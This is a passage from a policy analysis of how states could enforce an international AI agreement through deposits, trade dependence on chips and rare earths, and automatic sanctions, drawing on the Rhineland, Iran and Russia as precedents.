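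The Allies used the pledge in January 1925, when they refused to leave the first zone, around Cologne, on schedule because Germany had not met its disarmament obligations. They left about a year later, after Germany had made some concessions on disarmament and signed the Locarno treaties, in which it accepted its western borders. So the threat to keep the land probably had some effect on what Germany did openly.

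The Allied occupation of the Rhineland did not stop Germany from secretly violating the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty banned a German air force, but from 1925, while the occupation was still under way, the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. The Germans evidently thought they could keep the school going without losing the Rhineland.

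Even Germany's open compliance had other possible causes. Its army was limited to 100,000 men and could not have fought France. Gustav Stresemann, its foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, thought meeting some of the demands was the best way to get the others revised. The German economy also depended on American loans. And France had shown it would use force beyond the pledged territory in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, after Germany fell behind on deliveries of timber and coal. Germany printed money to pay workers there to strike, which made its inflation much worse.

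Some French officials wanted a Rhineland separate from Germany and supported local separatists in 1923, so Germany could not be sure, even if it complied fully, that France wanted to give the land back. Britain opposed the occupation of the Ruhr, so the Allies holding German territory also disagreed about how severe the penalty should be.

The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, four and a half years early, as part of a new settlement on reparations. Hitler reintroduced conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later. Even on the original timetable, the Allies would have left in January 1935. Returning the pledge in scheduled stages made sense only if the danger shrank over time, and refunding an AI deposit on fixed dates would repeat the mistake.

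### Iran's oil money

Iran's case is closer to a modern escrow, although Iran never chose to pledge the money. US sanctions had forced the buyers of its oil to hold their payments in accounts that Iran could use only for limited purposes. By 2013, Iran had roughly $100 billion abroad that it could not freely use. Under an interim nuclear deal that November, the United States and five other powers agreed to release $4.2 billion to Iran in eight instalments over six months.

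Six instalments of $550 million fell due on fixed dates. Two of $450 million depended on Iran's progress in diluting uranium enriched to nearly 20%, a fairly short step from weapons-grade material. The last payment also required the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to confirm that Iran had met its commitments. Everyone therefore knew beforehand that Iran would lose the remaining instalments and the prospect of further relief if it stopped complying.

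Iran kept its promises by diluting half of its near-20% enriched uranium, starting to convert the rest to a form harder to enrich further, and giving inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. The parties extended the deal twice, with further payments to Iran, which had received nearly $12 billion by the time of the full agreement in July 2015.

The instalments were probably not the main reason. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and the $4.2 billion was small compared with the money and trade that a final agreement would restore. Iranians had also just elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to improve relations and get sanctions lifted. But paying in instalments made the bargain easier to start, because neither side had to trust the other with much at once. If Iran had stopped complying after the third instalment, it would have kept $1.55 billion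 but not received the rest.

An AI agreement could likewise tie payments to steps that inspectors can check, for example by returning part of a state's deposit when it registers its chips or opens a data centre to inspection. But much of what an AI agreement requires is continued restraint, which a state can abandon the day after it is paid. Diluted uranium takes time to enrich again, whereas a state that still has its chips can restart a paused training run at once.

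Later events would worry any state asked to leave money with a rival. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian money moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, from which Iran could pay for humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, US officials said that Iran would not be able to use the money for the time being, a decision unrelated to whether Iran had kept its side of the exchange.

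### Russia's reserves

Russia had far more at stake than Germany or Iran. In February 2022 its central bank held about $640 billion in reserves, of which Western governments could freeze roughly $300 billion. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and within days the United States, the European Union and their allies had frozen that money. By the earlier arithmetic, a guaranteed loss of $300 billion should deter a government from anything it values at less than that.

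But the loss was not certain before the invasion. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions without publicly saying that they would freeze the reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a month later that nobody who predicted the sanctions could have imagined the freeze. If the Russian government had put the chance of a freeze at 20%, the expected loss would have been only $60 billion. The invasion is therefore stronger evidence that holding assets rivals can freeze does not deter a state on its own, but only weak evidence against a bond with published rules for forfeiture.

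Lavrov may have exaggerated. The United States had already frozen the reserves of other governments, including Afghanistan's in 2021. Russia had sold most of its US Treasury securities in 2018 and moved much of the money into euros, perhaps because it expected Europe to be more reluctant to freeze its assets. It had also faced fairly mild sanctions after annexing Crimea in 2014. Alternatively, President Putin may have expected a quick victory and valued control of Ukraine so highly that no plausible financial loss would have stopped him. An AI bond would have the same difficulty deterring a leader who saw the technology as essential to the nation's survival.

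The freeze did not end the war either. High energy prices gave Russia a current account surplus of more than $220 billion in 2022, so it soon replaced much of the frozen money. A state that gained a powerful AI system by defecting might replace a forfeited bond even faster.

The holders' actions since then show how hard it is to complete a forfeiture. About €210 billion of the money is in the European Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. In 2024, the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to repay the loan from the profits on the frozen assets, without taking the assets themselves. Until a decision in December 2025 removed the deadline, the European Union had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so any member could end it.

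At a summit the following week, European leaders considered using the assets to back a much larger loan to Ukraine. Belgium, in much the same position as the neutral holder described earlier, objected that it could be left to pay if Russia won a legal claim. Russia's central bank had already sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about $230 billion. The leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

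The assets also became something to bargain over. A US draft peace plan that became public in November 2025 would have put $100 billion of them into rebuilding Ukraine, with the United States taking half the profits. Much of the rest would have gone into a joint US-Russian investment fund. Russia would have regained some benefit from money that other governments had presented as security for its debt to Ukraine. In Schelling's account, this kind of bargaining weakens a penalty.

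### Whether states will still leave assets abroad

A government whose foreign assets might one day be frozen, as Russia's were, now has a reason to keep its wealth at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade, and foreign governments cannot freeze gold held in a country's own vaults. China's holdings of US Treasury securities fell from about $1 trillion at the start of 2022 to $564 billion in September 2026.

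The freeze may explain only part of this. Rising interest rates reduced the market value of bonds after 2022, China may have moved some of its holdings to accounts in other countries, and central banks also buy gold to protect against inflation. The freeze does not seem to have driven most investors away. Foreigners' total holdings of Treasury securities rose over the same period from about $7.7 trillion to $9.24 trillion, although private investors own much of that. The dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell only from about 59% at the end of 2021 to about 57% in late 2025.

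An AI agreement would need a deposit from one of the states most likely to quarrel with the West, so the behaviour of those states matters more here than the averages. The freeze showed China that Western governments will impose a heavy financial penalty, which makes the threat of forfeiture more credible. It also showed that they will choose their own grounds for doing so, and China might reasonably fear losing its deposit in a dispute unrelated to AI.

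To overcome that fear, the United States and its allies would have to give up the right to touch the deposit except over a breach of the AI agreement. China could not rely on their promise to do this, so the money would have to be somewhere they could not easily reach, and in a currency whose issuer could not block payment. Gold in a neutral country would come closer to meeting these conditions than dollars or euros. China would also want the United States to put something of similar importance at risk, since otherwise China would be the only party that a foreign government could punish at will.

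## Economic dependence as a penalty for defection

Economic dependence can penalize defection without requiring either state to put down a deposit. If China relies on American chips and the United States relies on Chinese minerals, each can threaten to stop supplying the other if the other breaks an AI agreement.

### How lost trade differs from a bond

Unlike the loss of a bond, the loss from a trade cutoff can't be known exactly until the trade stops, and the value of the goods is a poor guide to it. China earned only about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets) and the magnets made from them. Yet *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium, one of these metals, would cut US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion.

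Losing trade can also leave a country worse off than if it had never traded. Replying to reviewers of his work in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Dale Copeland gives an example in which trade adds 7 to an economy of 100. If the trade stops, the economy falls from 107 to 95, a loss of 12 rather than 7, because adjusting to the loss of trade is costly.

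A state can unilaterally reduce what it would lose by defecting if it stockpiles minerals or builds its own chip factories. Neither step breaks a rule, whereas taking back half its deposit would openly break the agreement.

The loss also grows with commerce, which may grow much more slowly than the temptation to defect. Suppose losing trade with a rival would cost a state $300 billion today, and this loss grows by 5% a year. By year 4 it would be $365 billion, while the temptation in the dollar example would have risen from $50 billion to $800 billion.

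### The cost of carrying out the threat

A state that punishes a breach by cutting off trade loses sales, supplies and jobs itself, whereas it would lose little by keeping a forfeited deposit. The condition for compliance must therefore include another factor, the chance that the injured state will actually cut off trade. It will do so only if it expects to gain more than it loses, for example by stopping the forbidden project or discouraging the next breach.

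A defector's expected loss is then the damage from losing the trade, multiplied by the chance of detection, the weight for delay and the chance that its partner carries out the threat. The table uses the invented loss of $300 billion, keeps the earlier values for detection and delay, and assumes no bond.

| Chance that the partner cuts off trade | Defector's expected loss ($ billion) | Last year it would be enough |
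|---|---|---|
| 100% | 228 | 2 |
| 50% | 114 | 1 |
| 20% | 46 | none |

More trade can make the threat to cut it off less believable. Suppose a cut-off would cost the injured state $100 billion, and punishing the breach is worth $150 billion to it. The state would punish the breach. If trade doubled, the cut-off would cost it $200 billion, and it would rather let the breach pass. The defector could then expect no penalty, even though a cut-off would cost it twice as much as before.

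Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that if trade makes fighting more expensive for one state, its enemy may be more willing to escalate, so trade could make war more or less likely overall.

A threat to cut off trade is easier to believe if the cut-off also hampers the forbidden project, because the injured state then gains directly from carrying out the threat. Refusing to sell chips to a state that is secretly training a large model might slow the training, but refusing to buy its clothes would not.

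### Why expected trade matters more than current trade

Liberal scholars argue that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it, while realists argue that dependence makes states feel vulnerable and so more likely to fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland thinks either can happen, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. A state that expects it to continue has a reason to stay on good terms, but one that expects to be cut off may fight for what it needs.

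One of Copeland's main cases is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. After the United States stopped selling it oil, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed. Copeland says Japan moved definitively toward war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent.

The threat of losing trade deters a state from defecting only if the state expects to keep that trade by complying. If the Chinese government expects the United States to restrict chip sales whatever China does, a threat to restrict them gives it no reason to comply. The United States would have to make a believable promise to keep selling if China complies, as well as a believable threat to stop if it doesn't.

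Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, and found support for his theory in 86.7% of them. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, finds the evidence unpersuasive because the sample covers only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep the peace in cases like that, Copeland's method would miss it. Monteiro and Debs add that such studies do not explain which objective conditions lead governments to expect more or less trade. But Fordham accepts that expected future trade is the right thing to measure, and a penalty relies on that part of the argument.

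### Trade with the rival and trade with everyone else

A state that can easily buy and sell elsewhere has little to fear from losing one partner. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) models this with two countries negotiating over a dispute. Each knows its own prospects in a war better than the other does, and may exaggerate them to win concessions. Talks are most likely to fail when peace is worth only slightly more than war. Trade between the two countries makes peace worth more, but trade with the rest of the world makes each less willing to compromise because it softens the loss if they fight.

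Martin and colleagues tested the model on military disputes between 1950 and 2000, from shows of force to full wars. They also estimated how likely a dispute between countries less than 1,000 km apart would have been in 2000 if trade had returned to its 1970 level.

| Level of trade | Estimated chance of a military dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back to its 1970 level | 4.81% |
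| Trade with the rest of the world back to its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back to their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade raised the chance of a dispute between neighbours by about 21%, because trade with the rest of the world increased the risk more than trade with each other reduced it. The evidence that trade between two countries reduces conflict was statistically weaker, which Martin and colleagues attribute to poor trade data for countries that had fought.

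These numbers are weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave, since the effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart. The study also measured military disputes rather than broken agreements. But the mechanism seems relevant to a penalty for defection. The United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, according to Fishman, so a country shut out of its market can still sell to the rest of the world. In 2025, US tariffs sharply reduced China's exports to the United States, yet China's total exports reached a record.

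### China's dollar reserves as collateral

Lenders to foreign governments have long faced a similar problem, because no court can force a sovereign state to repay. A common assumption was that poor countries repay to avoid losing the gains from trade. Dooley, Garber and Folkerts-Landau doubt that this threat secures repayment of more than trivial amounts. They argue that large flows of capital between countries require collateral.

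Three economists argued that China's dollar reserves were collateral for the factories that foreign companies built there. China could seize the factories, and the companies' governments could do little to recover them. But China had sold the United States more goods than it bought, and had taken American debt in return. If China seized the factories, the United States could refuse to pay that debt. According to *Rebalancing the Global Economy*, the economists calculated that in 2006 investors would have required 90% of China's reserves, then just over $1 trillion, as collateral for direct investment.

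If this is right, China once in effect left a very large pledge with its main rival. But it never agreed to do so, and it may have built up its reserves mainly to hold down the value of its currency or to protect itself in a financial crisis. It has since reduced its holdings of US government debt, as any state can when no agreement fixes the size of the pledge. The doubt about trade is a more useful lesson for an AI agreement, because if losing trade would not make a government repay a large loan, it is unlikely to make one give up a large advantage in AI.

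### Chokepoints

Some kinds of trade are much harder to replace than others. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) argues that economic networks tend to form hubs, through which most of the money, goods or information passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the *chokepoint effect*) and watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*). Economic threats would be less effective if countries in a global economy depended on each other about equally, as many scholars once expected.

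With its allies' agreement, the United States could monitor the messages that banks use to arrange international payments and shut foreign banks out of the network. It could also collect information from internet companies on its territory, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off from the internet. A state can therefore use a network hub as a penalty only if it has the legal power to shut others out of it, and sometimes only if its allies agree.

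The panopticon effect matters for AI because a country that supplies most of a rival's chips knows roughly how many the rival has. Inspectors could compare that estimate with the number the rival has declared. A rival that learned to make its own chips would be harder to monitor as well as to punish.

Fishman gives three tests for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must control nearly the whole market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. Closing the chokepoint must hurt the target far more than the country that closes it.

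The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020, but this dependence failed the second test because American factories quadrupled their output of the most protective type within a year of the Covid-19 outbreak. US trade with Canada fails the third test. Canada sends the United States more than 75% of its exports, but a 25% tariff would have cost each American household about $700 by one estimate, and the US government exempted most Canadian goods.

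AI chips and rare earths come closer to working as penalties for defection. Nvidia sells more than 85% of AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. A new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. China earns so little from these exports that stopping them would cost it almost nothing, which solves much of the problem that a penalty also hurts the state imposing it.

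### Europe and Russian energy

Europe's energy trade with Russia was a large test of whether dependence restrains a rival. In 2021 the European Union got about 45% of its imported gas from Russia, and Europe bought about three-quarters of the gas Russia exported. German governments had defended the trade for decades, partly as a way to keep relations peaceful, but Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

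Europe then delayed the penalty because sanctions would also hurt its own economy. The European Union stopped importing Russian coal in August 2022 and most Russian oil that arrived by sea in December, more than nine months after the invasion. It did not ban Russian gas that year. Fishman notes that President Biden also refrained from aggressive sanctions on Russian oil, although polls showed that most Americans would have accepted higher fuel prices. If President Putin expected this reluctance, Europe's dependence may have made the invasion more attractive to him.

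Russia also failed when it tried to coerce Europe by restricting the same trade. Its state gas company, Gazprom, reduced deliveries during 2022 and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. European gas prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual level, but European governments continued to support Ukraine, and Europe bought liquefied gas from elsewhere and used less gas. By 2024 Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports had fallen to about 19%, and Gazprom had reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

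This is strong evidence that heavy trade does not prevent a major breach when a leader wants something badly enough. It is weaker evidence that trade has no effect, because trade may have discouraged smaller or earlier breaches. Fordham's criticism of Copeland also applies here.

### Chips and rare earths since 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips and AI, in the words of Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. This is a policy of denial, which aims to keep a rival from getting the means to build something. The restrictions could not also deter China, because they applied whatever China did.

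China's controls on rare earths had a clearer effect on policy. It imposed them in April 2025 in response to new US tariffs. Within weeks Ford had temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and the arms maker Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral used in its Tomahawk missiles. The United States agreed to scale back the tariffs in exchange for relief from the controls. It had other reasons to lower them, since they had climbed above 100% and alarmed investors. American pressure may also have had some effect. The United States had blocked sales of chip-design software to China in late May, and it allowed them again as part of the settlement.

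The two countries repeated the exchange that autumn. The United States tightened its export rules, and in October China announced controls on products containing its rare earths, wherever in the world they were sold. The United States withdrew its new rules, and China suspended its October controls.

In August 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some less advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that a payment does not reduce a security risk. It also warned that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which had restricted their own sales at American request, might be less willing to do so again.

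In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) by FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the sale. FDD also reported that China planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes. A year later Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, which suggests that it did limit its purchases.

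The truce on rare earths now depends on short extensions. China's suspension of the October controls was due to end in November 2026, but China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now runs to January 10 and also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Both governments formalised the extension shortly before their presidents met, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

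The meeting did not produce a further extension. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said on November 20 that China would first have to ship more rare earths, and faster, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). A few days later China extended a separate suspension of restrictions on other critical minerals to January 27, Open Magazine reported in *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

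Short extensions keep the threat immediate, but they are a poor basis for a penalty. An American company that can count on Chinese magnets for only two months will look for another supplier. By Copeland's reasoning, a government with such a short guarantee also has little future trade to lose by defecting.

China's threats changed American behaviour twice, but they only had to persuade the United States to reverse tariffs and export rules that it could restore later. Persuading a government to give up an AI system it considers decisive would be much harder. The chip controls had a different effect. FDD reported that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers struggled to improve their models for lack of computing power, but that China remained committed to using AI in its armed forces.

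The most dramatic result came in 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American parts, including Qualcomm's chips. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. President Xi asked President Trump for a reprieve, and Trump agreed. To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. The cutoff had therefore secured a deposit against future violations, although from a company rather than a state.

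### How using a threat weakens it

Every use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to find a way around it. Japan began to do this after China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010. It funded mines and processing elsewhere, and its reliance on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly the next decade. In February 2026 the United States invited ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss breaking China's hold on the same market. Its proposed trade zone for critical minerals would set minimum prices so that new mines could survive Chinese competition. Bessent thinks the United States could end China's leverage within two years, but Fishman calls this optimistic.

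China has done the same with money and chips. It launched its own international payments system in 2015, after the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia over Crimea. About 1,700 institutions now take part. The system does not rival the dollar, but Fishman thinks China mainly wants something it could expand quickly in a crisis. When one target leaves a shared market, others may follow, because each departure makes the market less valuable to the countries that remain.

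Standby capacity of this kind can weaken the penalty without changing trade statistics. A country with a spare payment system, or a magnet factory running at a tenth of its capacity, can import as much as before while having much less to lose if trade is cut off.

If the threat is large enough, however, this erosion may matter less than the growing temptation to defect. Suppose losing Chinese rare earths would cost the United States $600 billion, and China would certainly cut them off after a proven breach. If the chance of detection and the weight for delay are the same as before, the threat would deter defection through year 3. If American efforts to find substitutes halved the damage every two years, the threat would still deter defection through year 2.

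A threat that a state never carries out would avoid this erosion, but rivals may stop believing it. Fishman thinks this has happened to the United States, whose government tends to retreat as soon as markets fall. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the United States eased its sanctions on Russian and Iranian oil to bring prices down. A government planning to break an AI agreement would notice how quickly its rival gives up.

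### Deepening dependence on purpose

If dependence deters, states could try to create more of it as AI becomes more valuable. According to Fishman, the United States should make China more dependent on American technology and threaten to withdraw it if the goal is to deter an invasion of Taiwan, but should withhold the technology now if the goal is to make an invasion less likely to succeed. The US government has been divided on this, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick speaking of getting China "addicted" to American chips while other officials want tighter controls.

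One objection is that the chips also strengthen the rival. FDD argues that selling the H200 would help China's growing military, and Copeland sees a similar trade-off in all trade between great powers. The state that gains more from trade usually becomes more vulnerable to losing it, so its partner gains leverage but also helps it grow. Copeland gives China's growth since 1985 as one example.

As a rough test, the penalty condition implies that each extra dollar a defector would lose offsets 76 cents of temptation. This assumes the usual chance of detection and weight for delay, and a partner that is certain to carry out the threat. Suppose a larger supply of chips raises the cost of a cut-off by $50 billion, but also raises the temptation by $80 billion because the buyer could build a dangerous system sooner. The larger supply weakens the agreement because it adds only $38 billion of deterrence,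 less than the added temptation.

Threatening to cut off chip supplies also has a practical weakness, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If a state replaced its chips evenly over four years, a four-month cut-off would stop it from renewing only about 8% of them. A defector that needed four months to train its model would hardly be affected. The threat would work better if each chip needed a new digital licence every few weeks, as with the locked chips described earlier.

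Renting out computing power would allow a much faster penalty, since the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access at once. The customer would then need time to replace the lost capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre typically takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They do not give a figure for China. A state could avoid the wait by building spare capacity beforehand.

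| What one side supplies | When a cut-off would start to hurt | Time needed to replace it | Effect on the buyer's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips without licences | Slowly, as installed chips age | Probably years | Strengthens it, even after a cut-off |
| Rented computing power | At once | About two years, if the buyer has no spare capacity | Strengthens it until the cut-off |
| AI services | At once | Perhaps weeks, if similar models are free to download | Little, if the services are already permitted |
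| Refined rare earths | When stocks run out | Two to nine years | Little |

Countries have begun to share computing power, but mostly with partners they trust. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI data centre in France for Emirati use, with up to $50 billion of joint investment. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* presents this as a model for countries that can't be self-sufficient and don't want to be at another state's mercy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want countries to pool computing power, but only among democracies, so they can stay ahead of authoritarian states. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity in 2025, so it has the least reason to share, even though it could offer a rival more than any other country could.

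Just Security recommends formal guarantees that nobody will cut off a partner's access. An AI agreement would need a narrower promise that a state keeps its access as long as it complies and loses it if an independent panel finds a breach. Without such a promise, China would probably keep building its own data centres.

Charging for access makes a threat to cut off trade harder to carry out, so a government that wants the threat believed should not profit from that trade. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. At that level, a 25% share would bring the US government about $4 billion a year, which it would lose if it punished China by stopping the sales. That sum is small for the United States, but Nvidia would lose far more and would lobby against a cut-off.

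The United States would also have to depend on China for something. Rare earths could serve this purpose for a few years, and Fishman mentions batteries and pharmaceuticals as other sources of Chinese leverage. But he expects American chokepoints to last longer than Chinese ones. A US government that promised to remain dependent on Chinese minerals would have to abandon its policy of reducing that dependence, which has wide support at home. Congress would probably find a cash deposit easier to accept.

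### If AI replaces the imports

AI could at first make losing trade a stronger penalty. As hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on AI, losing access to a foreign system would do more damage each year. Fishman thinks American models could become another chokepoint if the United States keeps its lead. Dependence on foreign AI is one of the few kinds that might grow as fast as the temptation to defect. States could also trade permitted AI services without selling the hardware to train forbidden ones. The threat to cut off access would fail if the buyer could download a similar model and run it on its own chips.

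Building AI also takes physical goods. Just Security cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to roughly what Japan uses today. Wind and solar power could supply much of it, but many of the panels, turbines and batteries come from China. If China stopped exporting them, this would slow the construction of new power plants more than it would hurt existing ones, since an installed solar panel works for 25 to 30 years.

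Economic dependence could later become a weaker penalty if advanced AI can design better chips, find substitutes for scarce materials or run factories that make what a country used to import. A chokepoint works only while substitutes are out of reach, and AI could shorten that time. Mines and factories would still take time to build, but a defector would need only enough stock to last until its new AI system could help replace its imports.

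Suppose a state has a year's supply of rare earths and expects a forbidden AI system to find a substitute for them within that year. Losing the trade would then do it almost no harm. Inspectors could treat unusual stockpiling as a warning, much like a missed top-up, but many governments already stockpile critical minerals for ordinary reasons. The parties could agree to limit stocks, but they would have to enforce the limit, and each would be asking the other to remain vulnerable.

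## Sanctions that escalate automatically

With an automatic sanction, the parties decide on the response to a breach when they sign the agreement, and each measure takes effect on schedule unless somebody stops it. A state that only threatens to cut off trade still has to decide whether to do it after the breach. Both kinds of trade sanction depend on the defector's need for the trade, but under an automatic one the defector can't count on its partner hesitating.

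### What counts as a breach, and who decides

Automatic sanctions work best when the breach is something inspectors can count. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. An inspector who found 200 H100s in an unregistered building would have little to interpret. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, but this would be a much worse trigger for sanctions because experts could disagree about what an experiment was for.

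Inspectors can also measure training computation, but researchers disagree about where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate training above thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Any fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year.

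Some of the proposals would therefore have governments review the limit every year. But if the United States and China both had to approve each change, either could keep the limit loose by doing nothing. It would be safer for the agreement to cut the limit to a third of its level each year unless both states vote to leave it unchanged.

Somebody then has to certify that a breach has happened. If any party can do so alone, sanctions start quickly, but a rival can trigger them dishonestly. If a council that includes the accused state has to agree, sanctions may never start. An independent panel, like the one suggested earlier for bonds, reduces both risks if it has a deadline. If the panel misses the deadline, the mildest sanction should take effect anyway, because otherwise the accused state will gain by stalling.

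### The steps of the ladder

The first steps should be mild and easy to reverse, because some alarms will be false. Suppose monitors watch 200 data centres, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any month. They would raise about 2.4 false alarms a year. If an independent second check wrongly confirmed 5% of these, a false alarm would be confirmed about once every eight years. An unconfirmed alarm could therefore justify extra inspections or a pause in one building's work, but a state should forfeit its bond only if the second check confirms the alarm.

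The time between steps matters as much as their size. Suppose a sanctions ladder has four equal steps, the first imposed on the day of the ruling, and the defector needs four more months to finish its project. If the steps are three months apart, the defector faces only half the penalty before it finishes. If they are two weeks apart, it faces the full penalty within six weeks.

The parties also have to decide who can stop sanctions from escalating. If one vote is enough, the defector or an ally will cast it, but if nobody can stop the escalation, nobody can correct a mistake. A compromise would let the panel pause escalation once, for a week or two, if the accused state gives inspectors full access.

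Finally, a sanction needs a condition for ending it, because a state that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to stop violating the agreement. The state should have to end the training run, destroy the partly trained model under supervision, and account for its chips. If it keeps the model, it may finish training it later. Licences and trade could then return in stages once the state has met these conditions, but it would not get back the money it forfeited.

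### Why the punisher may prefer to forgive

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a breach ends cooperation for good, after which each state gets 1 a year. Both would do better to resume cooperating and get 3 a year each. A state that expects this to happen has little to fear from defecting. Game theorists call a punishment *renegotiation-proof* if, once it is due, the parties cannot all do better by agreeing to drop it.

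A punishment can pass this test if the injured state gains from it. Suppose that after a breach the defector must comply for a year while the injured state does not. The defector gets 0 that year instead of 3, and the injured state gets 5, so the injured state doesn't want to waive the punishment. At a discount factor of 0.8, losing 3 next year is equivalent to losing 2.4 today, which is more than the 2 the defector gains from the breach.

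Longer punishments deter more, but they work only if the defector would rather accept the punishment than refuse it. If refusing restarts the punishment, the defector in this example would accept at most four years, which is enough to deter a temptation of about 7.1. The threat of ending cooperation permanently would deter a temptation of 8 if it were credible.

In an AI agreement, the injured state's gain from punishing a breach would have to be money, because nobody would want it to build a forbidden AI model as compensation. If a trade sanction costs it $20 billion and it receives $25 billion from the defector's bond, it gains $5 billion by keeping the sanction in place. It would still lose by inventing a breach to collect the money if the agreement is worth $40 billion to it, as in the earlier example.

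Automatic rules make forgiveness slow and conspicuous, but they can't rule it out, because the governments that wrote them can agree to rewrite them. Forgiveness is sometimes the better outcome. A defector might offer to hand over its model and chips in return for a milder penalty, which could make everyone safer, but it has no reason to make that offer if nobody has the power to accept.

### Snapback and Iran

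UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and suspended earlier UN sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, so the resolution made the return of the old ones automatic. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could not block their return, because a single Western permanent member could veto continued relief.

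The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council disregarded the attempt. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, used the mechanism in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Iran begins to exceed the limits |
| August 28, 2025 | The three European states notify the Council |
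| September 8 | The Council's president introduces a draft to continue the relief |
| September 19 | The draft gets 4 of the 9 votes it needs |
| September 26 | A six-month extension also gets 4 votes |
| September 27 | The 30 days end |
| October 18 | Resolution 2231 was due to expire |

The snapback process took only 30 days, but the Europeans waited six years to start it, until the power to do so was about to expire. At the September 19 vote, France said that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Europeans probably waited because using snapback would end what was left of the deal. They had also offered Iran an extension if it cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and negotiated seriously.

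China and Russia do not accept that the sanctions came back. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The organisation also reported analysts' warnings that China and Russia might obstruct the sanctions committee and its panel of experts.

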